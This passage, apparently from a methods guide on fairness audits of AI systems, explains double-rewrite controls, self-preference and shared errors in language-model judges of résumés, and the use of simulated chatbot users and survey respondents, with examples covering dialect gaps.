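A control rewrite can remove the effect of rewriting itself. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses this kind of control to study systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The researchers measure how much performance drops when they blank out the correct answer in a text, then subtract the drop caused by blanking out something else of the same size. In a résumé audit, the control could be a version in which the generator changes only the house number.

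*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a second rewrite as the control. It studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to find out how much an attribute such as length or a positive tone affects the score. The method applies to any system that scores text, including one that ranks résumés.

Let R(y) be the score of a text *y*, let W be 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(y, w) be the text after a model has rewritten it to have W = w. For an original with W = 1, the two ways to estimate the attribute's effect are

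single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For an original that has the attribute, the model removes it and then puts it back, and the double rewrite compares the scores of the two rewritten texts. The original's score isn't used. For an original without the attribute (W = 0), the model adds it and then removes it, and the estimate is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). The overall effect is the average of these estimates over all the originals.

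Suppose a ranker ignores sex and gives a woman's résumé a score of 70. A model rewrites it as a man's résumé and also polishes the prose, as it does in every rewrite. The polish adds 2 points, so the man's version scores 72, and comparing it with the original shows a false 2-point advantage for men. When the model turns the man's version back into a woman's résumé, the prose stays polished, so the score is still 72. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct difference, 72 − 72 = 0.

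The example assumes that polishing an already polished text adds nothing to its score. If each pass added another 2 points, the second rewrite would score 74 and the method would give −2.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite works under two main assumptions:

1. The unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. They come from the same probability distribution whether the model is adding the attribute or removing it.
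2. The score is a sum of two separate parts. One part depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never alters, and the other depends on features that rewriting may alter.

Write the score as A(W, Z) + B(ξ), where Z stands for the features that stay the same and ξ for those that may change. For an original with W = 1, the double rewrite gives

A(1, Z) + B(ξ₂) − A(0, Z) − B(ξ₁)

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the first and second rewrites. Under the first assumption, B(ξ₁) and B(ξ₂) have the same average, so they cancel over many texts. What remains is A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), the true effect. The theorem also requires bounded scores and a random sample that includes texts with and without the attribute. The estimate is then correct on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for *n* texts. Reber and colleagues stress that the theorem only proves that the method can work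 under some conditions.

To test the double rewrite on cases where they knew the right answer, the researchers took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on a reward model's score, but typing errors lower it, and GPT-4o corrected them whenever it rewrote a review. One review with errors in 30% of its words scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and after a second rewrite to begin with a vowel again, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across all the reviews, the single rewrite's error grew as the researchers added more typing errors, but the double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero.

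In another test, the scorer was a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and the attribute was length. The researchers selected sets of about 9,000 reviews, with long reviews increasingly likely to be positive from one set to the next. A plain comparison of long and short reviews became badly wrong. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although those from the single rewrite drifted slightly as the correlation increased. The second rewrite therefore matters most when the rewriter changes something that strongly affects the score. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

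In the ManpowerGroup pipeline, the auditor could have the generator rewrite each demographic version as a neutral one, then compare the scores of the two. If all nine versions scored higher because the generator polished the text, the increase should disappear in this comparison.

### Why stereotypes do not cancel

Suppose the ranker still ignores sex, but the rewriter now also adds experience worth 2 points when writing a man's résumé and removes it when writing a woman's.

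| | Polish only | Polish and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's original | 70 | 70 |
| Rewritten as a man's | 72 | 74 |
| Rewritten back as a woman's | 72 | 72 |
| Advantage for men, single rewrite | +2 | +4 |
| Advantage for men, double rewrite | 0 | +2 |
| True advantage for men | 0 | 0 |

The double rewrite removes the effect of the polish but produces a false 2-point advantage for men. The first assumption has failed, because the rewriter's changes now depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter adds experience when it changes a woman to a man and removes it when it changes a man to a woman, so the effect of experience looks exactly like an effect of sex. This could easily happen in practice, given the gap in experience that Guilbeault and colleagues found.

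An example from Reber and colleagues' data has the same problem. They asked GPT-4o to change the tone of an answer from positive to negative and leave everything else the same. The original answer listed what a degree in criminal justice enables a person to do, but the rewrite listed what the degree doesn't enable a person to do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when a second rewrite restored the positive tone. The method attributes the whole difference to tone, although the first rewrite also reversed the meaning.

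The second assumption can fail too. If the ranker gives 2 points for polish on a man's résumé but only 1 on a woman's, the double rewrite will show a 1-point advantage for men. The ranker does treat polished résumés unequally, but this advantage doesn't apply to the unpolished original.

Double rewriting can therefore deal with grammar, formatting and general polish, but the auditor has to control the facts separately. A program can compare the experience, degrees and skills in each group's rewrites. If men's résumés gain half a year of experience on average and women's lose half a year, the first assumption doesn't hold. It would be better still to replace employers, dates and degrees with placeholders before rewriting and have a program restore them afterwards. Neither step would remove any differences in tone that depend on the direction of the rewrite, for example if the rewriter makes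 women sound warmer and men more decisive.

### Errors that remain with any number of pairs

Shin and Sala addressed a similar problem in panels of language models that grade text. The models may all give higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers, so their agreement doesn't prove that an answer is good. Shin and Sala's method, VoirDire, changes such features, records how much each model's score moves, and gives less weight to the scores that move most. With 32 pairs for each kind of change, it predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews with an average error of 0.51 stars, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. The gains on most other datasets were smaller.

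The method depends on rewrites that change the formatting but not the quality of the text, so Shin and Sala also analyzed what happens when a rewrite changes both. They divide the difference in scores between two versions into four parts:

z = U_C δ + U_Q r + U_E e + ξ

Here δ is the intended change, *r* is an accidental change in the quality that the models should be grading, *e* is any other unintended change, and ξ is random noise in the scores. The matrices U_C, U_Q and U_E convert each change into its effect on the models' scores. In a résumé audit, δ would be the change in the protected attribute, *r* the change in qualifications, and *e* the change in features such as tone and length.

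Adding more pairs reduces only the noise. Shin and Sala confirmed this in a simulation that used exact averages, as if they had unlimited pairs, and the estimates still got worse as more rewrites accidentally changed the quality.

They also calculated an upper limit on the damage. Without the other unintended changes, the error in their estimate of the squared score differences is at most

ρ + πR² + 2D√π · R

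where ρ is the contribution of noise, π is the share of rewrites that accidentally change the quality, R is the size of those accidental changes, and D is the size of the intended change. If D and R are both 1 and 4% of the rewrites are faulty, the πR² term is only 0.04, but the last term is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The last term reaches that size only if the faults move together with the intended change, as they would with a stereotyping generator. If they go in random directions, it disappears.

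A low fault rate is less reassuring when most of the faults favor the same group. Once an audit has enough pairs to make random error small, the auditor will usually learn more by reading a few hundred of them than by generating thousands more.

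## When one model writes the subjects and judges them

An auditor can easily end up using one model both to write the synthetic subjects and to judge them. For example, the auditor may generate résumés with GPT-4o to test hiring software that also runs on GPT-4o, perhaps without the vendor saying so. This causes two problems. First, self-preference raises the scores of text that resembles the model's own. Second, the writer and the judge share stereotypes, so the writer supplies the cues to which the judge responds. A model that associates men with seniority may write more senior careers for men and then give extra points for seniority. Closely related models, such as two from one company, can have the same problems.

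### A model that scores its own résumés

Guilbeault and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to write résumés and to score them. In the résumés it wrote, the women were younger and less experienced than the men. The researchers then asked it to give 39,560 of these résumés a score from 1 to 100 for quality and fit with the job title.

Scores rose with the applicant's age (r = 0.27), so age accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Some of that may reflect occupations whose applicants were both older and better rated. Each additional year of age went with about 0.04 more points when occupation and name were held constant. Age also helped men more than women, and older men got the highest scores. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

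In the formula for leakage, the writing step accounts for the 1.6-year difference in age, and the judging step accounts for the reward of 0.04 points per year of age. Multiplying them gives a loss for women of only about 0.06 points out of 100. The result suggests that the two steps can reinforce each other, though women lost little here.

Even this separation isn't clean, because the model wrote the résumés on which older applicants scored higher. It may have given those applicants more experience and better job titles, which a recruiter might reasonably reward. Scores also rose more steeply with age for men, which may be because GPT-4o mini gave men more credit for the same age or because it wrote more impressive careers for older men than for older women. The study can't separate these explanations because the same model wrote and judged the résumés. Swapping the names on the finished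 résumés and scoring them again would isolate the judging. Having recruiters score the résumés with the names removed would help show whether the older men's careers were better.

### Self-preference in résumé screening

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They had each model write a new summary for the top of every résumé, based on the rest of it. The model then saw only its own summary and the original, and chose the stronger one.

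After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the text, the five larger models showed a bias of 67 to 82 percentage points toward their own summaries. The bias is the difference between two selection rates, so 82 points for GPT-4o means that it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. In a simulation where ten résumés competed for four interviews, those with summaries written by the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

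Much of this may be a preference for machine-written prose in general. GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points, or 12 after the adjustment for text features. When Xu and colleagues used human raters' choices as the standard of quality, they found no significant self-preference between models, but the raters judged too few pairs to rule it out.

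Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's bias against human summaries from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Letting two small Llama models vote alongside the judge reduced the figures to 30 and 23. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would halve the bias, so much of the second improvement may just come from adding random votes. An auditor can't use either remedy on a product under test because that would change the product.

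Hiding which model wrote a text doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, whether or not they saw the writers' names. Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%.

### Separating self-preference from good writing

A judge that gives its own texts the highest scores may simply be right about them. To deal with this, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, divide the average support that judge *j* gives to writer *w* into four parts:

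support = μ + aⱼ + b_w + γⱼ_w

Here μ is the overall average, aⱼ is the judge's general generosity, b_w is the writer's general quality, and γⱼ_w is the effect specific to this pairing of judge and writer. We can remove the writer's quality from the result by comparing different judges' scores for the same writer, rather than one judge's scores for different writers.

In one experiment, four families of open models judged pairs of answers to general questions 9,312 times, and the choice of comparison made a large difference to the measured bias. Comparing writers made Qwen look biased toward its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. Comparing judges put the bias at 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. No judge evaluated answers it had written itself, so replacing a generator with another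 model from the same family may not remove this bias.

Familiarity is a plausible cause of the family bias. On average, judges assigned each word fragment about twice the probability in text from their own family as in other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated bias by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias.

The same correction shrinks the self-preference in a much larger test on job applications. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher four of the nine scored their own letters than their average for all writers when the CV was attached. The last column subtracts the average advantage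 the other eight judges gave the same writer, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Advantage for its own letters | Advantage beyond that from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | about +0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | about +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | about +0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | not calculated |

The judges largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters, especially when they weren't given the CVs. Pagan and colleagues traced most of this agreement to measurable features, such as how closely a letter matched the job advertisement and how readable it was. Every applicant had the same gender-neutral name, so the study doesn't show whether self-preference affects men and women differently.

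Models don't always favor their own families when judging. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference after subtracting both human scores and the scores of outside judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency for models to be lenient toward their own families. An auditor therefore has to measure self-preference for the specific models and task in the audit.

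Self-preference, where it exists, may also have no effect on a fairness audit. If a model wrote both versions of a résumé and gives both the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. Self-preference affects the result when the bonus differs between the versions. Suppose an auditor compares a person's original résumé with a version that the judging model rewrote to mention a disability. If the model takes off 3 points for the disability but adds 3 for the familiar prose, the audit will find no discrimination.

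### Whether another model family helps

A common precaution is to use different model families for writing and judging. This should reduce self-preference, but it removes the effect of a stereotype only if the two families don't share it.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different the families are. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairings themselves. They treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error, then calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlated. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. It was only 0.02 higher for two from the same company, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

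The human ratings may exaggerate the similarity, because any mistake in them appears as an error that all the models share. Kim and colleagues also found shared errors on multiple-choice questions with known answers, where this is less of a problem. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. The best models from two companies may therefore be less independent of each other than two weaker models.

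Adding more judges doesn't solve this either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Models from different companies also share stereotypes, as well as errors about job fit or test questions that don't necessarily involve stereotypes. *StereoTales* (2026) analyzed about 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages and found the same harmful associations in models from different providers. Judges can also share a preference. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between matched CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's,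 and all of them leaned toward the same gender.

So an auditor should use a model from a different family than the judge's to write the subjects, but agreement between two model families is weak evidence that a result is free of inherited bias.

### Crossing writers and judges

A crossed design shows how much of a result depends on the match between writer and judge. Two or more models write the subjects, and every judge scores every subject. In this invented example, each number is the average score for the men's résumés minus the average for the women's.

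| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés by writer A | 5 | 2 |
| Résumés by writer B | 3 | 4 |

Writer A and judge A are the same model, as are writer B and judge B. The gap averages (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5 points when the writer and judge match and (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 when they don't, so 2 points come from the match. Each writer and each judge contributes once to each average, so if writer A produced a larger gap with every judge, or judge A favored men in everyone's résumés, both averages would rise equally and the difference would stay the same. The same design works for conversations with a chatbot, where results can change with the model that plays the user.

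If each of the four gaps has a margin of error of 1 point and their errors are independent, the 2-point match effect also has a margin of 1 point. An auditor who can barely detect a 2-point gap in one cell therefore can't measure a 2-point match effect precisely either.

The design also doesn't show why the match matters. The model may write and reward the same stereotypes, or its self-preference may be stronger for men's résumés than for women's. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor could have a third model reword all the résumés without changing the facts or seeing the applicants' names. This should remove most of the familiar style, so any remaining match effect would probably come from the facts.

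A more serious limit is that the design can't reveal a stereotype common to both writers. Suppose both give women one year less experience than men, and both judges give 2 points for each year. This adds 2 points to all four cells. The match effect stays the same, and the 2 points look like part of the judges' own bias. Human-written résumés, with men's and women's names assigned at random, provide the missing comparison:

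| | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and judge are the same model | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Writer is the other model | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Human-written résumés | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Because the names are random, the last row measures only the effect of the name. The difference between 2.5 and 0.5 is the 2 points that both writers contributed. If judge A is the system under test, the effect of the name is 1 point, but an audit with judge A's own résumés would report a gap of 5 points, and switching to writer B would reduce this only to 3.

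The human résumés have to be free of machine-written text, which is hard to ensure with recent applications, so Xu and colleagues used an older collection. The résumés should also be similar to the generated ones in length, occupation and strength. Otherwise a judge biased toward machine-written prose might give nearly all the human résumés very low scores, leaving little room for a gap between men's and women's scores.

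An auditor who can add only one more set of résumés should usually choose human-written ones over a second model's, because they can expose what the models have in common, which comparing the two models would miss.

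## Testing a chatbot with simulated users

A customer-service chatbot has to hold a whole conversation, whereas a résumé-screening program only scores a document. The chatbot may misunderstand a customer, ask confusing questions or change the wrong order, and it may do so more often with some groups than with others. To measure this, an auditor needs customers from each group who all want the same thing. The auditor can create as many simulated users as the test needs, but the results are useful only if those users talk and react like the people they represent.

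### How an interactive test works

A widely used test called τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the chatbot being tested can't see. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a clicky one and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the right keyboard isn't available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The chatbot has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order, follow the shop's rules and make the change.

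A program then checks whether the shop's database is in exactly the expected state and whether the assistant gave the customer all the required information. Nobody has to read the conversations, so an auditor can run thousands of them. But the check is crude. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played the customers, and they rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures.

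### People and simulated users on the same tasks

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people on 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. To choose the tasks, they ran the test five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. They then took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from tasks that failed in every run to tasks that succeeded in every run.

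People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four tasks. The Americans were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar. Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of AAVE speakers aged 55 or older had only 22.

The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with AAVE speakers. The gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

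To measure how well simulated users predicted these results, the researchers adapted a statistic called the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ wᵢ · | hᵢ − sᵢ |, summed over the levels of difficulty

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level *i*, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. At the hardest level, for example, the assistant never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans, a gap of 30.8 points.

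| Group | Success with people | Calibration error, in points | Simulated minus human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 | −0.6 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 | +10.6 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | −2.1 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 | +16.6 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 | +3.8 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 | +6.5 |
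| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 | +6.3 |

The last column subtracts each human rate from 50%, the simulated users' average over the 18 tasks. It shows the direction of the mistakes, which the calibration error leaves out. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation underestimated the rate on some tasks and overestimated it on others, so its average was almost exactly right. For AAVE speakers, it overestimated the rate by more than 10 points on average.

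Some of the calibration error in every group probably comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. A task that failed five times might succeed on a sixth try, even with the same simulated user. But all the groups did the same tasks, so this can't easily explain why the error was so much larger for AAVE speakers.

### Why simulated users alone would have missed the gap

The simulated users had no dialect, age or country. The researchers had replaced the names in the instructions with codes such as "b63". An auditor with only these users would have found a 50% success rate but would have had no groups to compare.

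Giving simulated users an identity helps only if the simulation is equally wrong about each group. If *e* is the simulated success rate minus the human one, then for groups A and B

simulated gap = human gap + e_A − e_B

For the two dialects, this is 11.2 − 0.6 − 10.6 = 0.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried telling the model, for example, that it had an Indian name and lived in Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. They didn't try an AAVE-speaking simulated user.

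The choice of model to play the customer can affect the success rate almost as much as dialect did. Across all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers caution that the tasks may have been in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data.

The study doesn't establish why the assistant did worse with AAVE speakers. The assistant chose the right action but got details wrong, such as the item to exchange, in 39.0% of their tasks, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations with people, however, they attributed 62.2% of the failures to the customer and 24.5% to the assistant, so some of the gap could come from how participants followed the instructions. Race and dialect also coincided completely, so the 11.2-point gap is the total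 difference between the two groups, not the direct effect of dialect. The study tested only one assistant, a model from May 2024, and the gap may be larger, smaller or absent in current assistants.

### How simulated users behave

Simulated users are too polite. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, they used polite expressions, such as "please", "thank you" or an apology, in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. They also asked questions about twice as often as people did.

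Simulated users also make the assistant's work easier. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. Simulated customers often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might say only that they needed help with a return. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

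Asking the model to behave differently has had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulated users to one or two polite expressions per conversation, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

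A simulator's errors can also occur mostly with one kind of customer. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) gave a simulator the beginnings of real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, then compared the simulator's next message in each with the customer's. The simulator was nearly right about people who went on to buy. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. If one demographic group is more reluctant to buy than another, a simulator with this fault could hide the difference.

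Newer models differ in how they react to an assistant when simulating users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which an assistant clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user had said. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after disagreement and 8.2% after agreement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more after disagreement (43.4%) than after agreement (23.6%), but more than twice as often as real users in both cases. Most of this analysis relies on language models to label the messages, so the exact rates are uncertain.

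Simulation can work well for simpler questions, such as which chatbot people prefer overall. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a chatbot, and GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each person. The simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as the people did. But they picked the same favorite as the person they were imitating only 32.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. A fairness audit also needs the answers to be right for each group, and a correct overall ranking doesn't guarantee that.

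### Imitating dialects and language learners

An auditor looking for a dialect gap with simulated users would have to get a model to write in dialect. The most encouraging evidence comes from Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. They gave three models a few real examples of African American English, another name for AAVE, and had them continue interviews and tweets. Black Americans then rated the texts without knowing which were real.

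On a scale from −2 to +2 for sounding like something a Black American would say, the raters gave GPT-4o mini's interview passages 1.01 and the real passages 0.39. They didn't find most of the generated text mocking, though they leaned slightly toward calling Llama 3's tweets mocking. GPT-4o mini's high score may reflect exaggeration, because the raters saw many more dialect features in its passages than in the real ones (1.18 against 0.18).

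Counts of grammatical features show a different problem. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared 272 real interviews with 1,000 generated by each of three models, which received no examples. The table gives uses of each feature per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
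| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negatives ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be" ("He be doing too much") | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Gemma and Llama overused the best-known marker and underused the other two, while GPT-4o mini avoided all three. The two studies' results may differ because only Sandoval and colleagues supplied examples. Their raters may also have responded to slang and spelling, which the grammatical counts don't include.

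Dunlap and McCoy's prompts asked for life stories, and the models wrote about absent fathers, street violence and basketball as an escape. As with written profiles, asking for one feature of a group also produced others. If a simulated customer mentions hardship while returning a lamp, the assistant may respond to the hardship rather than the dialect.

Dialects with less written text may be harder to imitate. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) reports that 70% of a sample of model-written questions meant to be in Bavarian were in Standard German. Help from native speakers can make imitations better. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes a method for writing English dialects, designed with help from linguists who speak them. Other native speakers preferred its dialogues to those from earlier methods about 99% of the time, though this comparison doesn't show how close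 the dialogues are to real speech.

Results for language learners are similarly mixed. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, found that models reproduced some of the ways a person's first language affects their English, such as the trouble with tenses expected of Japanese and Korean speakers. But a model can reproduce a real habit far too often. In *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025), real Korean learners of English mixed the two languages in 7.2% of their turns, while a GPT model imitating them did so in 76.4%.

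### Checking the simulation for each group

An auditor should start by having some people from every group do a subset of the tasks with the same assistant. Zhou and colleagues recommend including easier and harder tasks from each domain. If 40 people per group complete four tasks each, the margin of error for a gap between two groups is about 11 points when success rates are near 50%. The margin is wider if each person's conversations tend to turn out alike. A study of this size can reveal large errors in a simulator's results for a group, but it is too small to confirm that those results are accurate to within a few points.

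If the auditor already has records of real conversations, Chen's method of comparing the next message takes less work. The auditor can compare the length, politeness, questions and objections in real and simulated messages separately for each group, then use the real rates to write better instructions for the simulated users. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) replaced labels such as "hesitant" with target levels for hedging, politeness and other habits. Six of the ten models they tested followed the personas more closely, although some of the writing became formulaic, repeating "Thank you so much!"

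Simulated users can sound more realistic without behaving more realistically. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that showing simulators real users' messages made their language more realistic for 11 of 12 models but didn't consistently improve how they gave feedback. If simulated users write in a dialect, people who speak it should rate real and generated messages without knowing which are which. A useful question to ask them, from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), is whether the dialect sounds "exaggerated, forced, or like a stereotype".

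The auditor should then run the audit with several user models, have each one play every group, and publish the range of results. A gap that appears with only one model probably comes from that model. The gap is more credible if it appears with all of them, but Zhou and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators can't replace a check with people.

Finally, the auditor should report the calibration error and the signed error for each group, not just an average. Suppose a simulation shows a gap of 5 points in favor of men, but it overestimates success by 2 points for men and 9 for women. By the formula above, the gap among real customers is 5 − 2 + 9 = 12 points. The auditor can also use the human conversations to make a more careful statistical correction. An auditor who couldn't recruit anyone from a group should state in the report that the results for that group come from simulation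 alone.

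## Simulated survey respondents and differences between groups

A silicon sample is easier to check than the simulated customers in a chatbot test because its members only have to answer questions, and a researcher can compare their answers with those of real people in an existing survey. The studies that have done so mostly agree that models simulate a whole population more accurately than the groups within it. Their findings about groups seem to conflict, though, with some reporting that models make people too alike and others that models make groups too different. Fairness research depends on getting group differences right because it is often about whether groups see or experience something differently.

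### How researchers make a silicon sample

Researchers usually base each simulated respondent on a participant in a real survey, as Argyle and colleagues did. They also choose how many questions to ask at once. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found 75 preprints that used the method. Researchers requested one or a few answers at a time ("slow" sampling) in 66 of them and a large set together ("fast" sampling) in 17. Eight preprints used both.

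Lam and colleagues compared slow and fast sampling using GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. They simulated 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and asked about immigration and about which actions can be justified. They simulated each person 30 times with each method. Fast sampling came closer to the human answers. It took 50 hours of computing time and cost $302, compared with 335 hours and $604 for slow sampling. Real people's answers influence one another, although researchers often prefer slow sampling because it prevents this in simulated answers.

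Both methods produced moderately accurate average answers, but the answers varied too little, and the correlations between opinions bore little resemblance to the real ones.

### Four things to compare

A researcher can compare a silicon sample with a real survey on the overall percentages, the variety of answers within each group, the gaps between groups, and individual people's answers. A sample can match the survey closely on some of these and poorly on others. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men support a proposal, and three researchers each simulate equal numbers of women and men.

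| | Women in favor | Men in favor | Overall | Gap | Individual answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points | |
| Simulation with the real shares | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points | 52% |
| Simulation with no difference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Caricature | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points | 60% |

All three simulations reproduce the overall result exactly. The caricature makes the gap five times too large and removes all disagreement among women and among men, but it also gets the most individual answers right. This is because the most accurate guess about someone when only their sex is known is the majority answer for that sex. A researcher who picks a model for its individual accuracy may therefore pick the one with the most stereotyped answers.

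Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers also means little without a baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) with a simple lookup table, which predicts that each person will give the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. The study used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries, with about 100 people per question.

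On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model did no better. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was right 62.2% of the time using the same characteristics. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right 17.0% to 24.9% of the time when they gave a single answer.

The lookup table has an advantage in this contest because it always gives the majority answer, like the caricature. A model that reproduced people's real disagreements would have to score lower. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked the models for a probability for each possible answer and calculated the log-loss:

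log-loss = −ln(p), averaged over all people

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. On the American questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.84 and the lookup table scored 0.81, which correspond to typical probabilities of 43% and 44%. On the World Values Survey, the model scored 1.88 and the table 1.85, or 15% and 16%. By this fairer measure, the model was only slightly worse than the table, but it still added nothing to what the characteristics alone could predict. However, a researcher needs real answers to build a lookup table, and people often use silicon samples because they have none.

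### Overall results

A good average can hide other faults. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on personas and rate how warmly they felt toward 11 social and political groups. Its average scores were close to those in the ANES, the American voter survey. But the literature review *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) lists the result as mixed, because the answers depended heavily on the prompt and misrepresented the opinions of groups.

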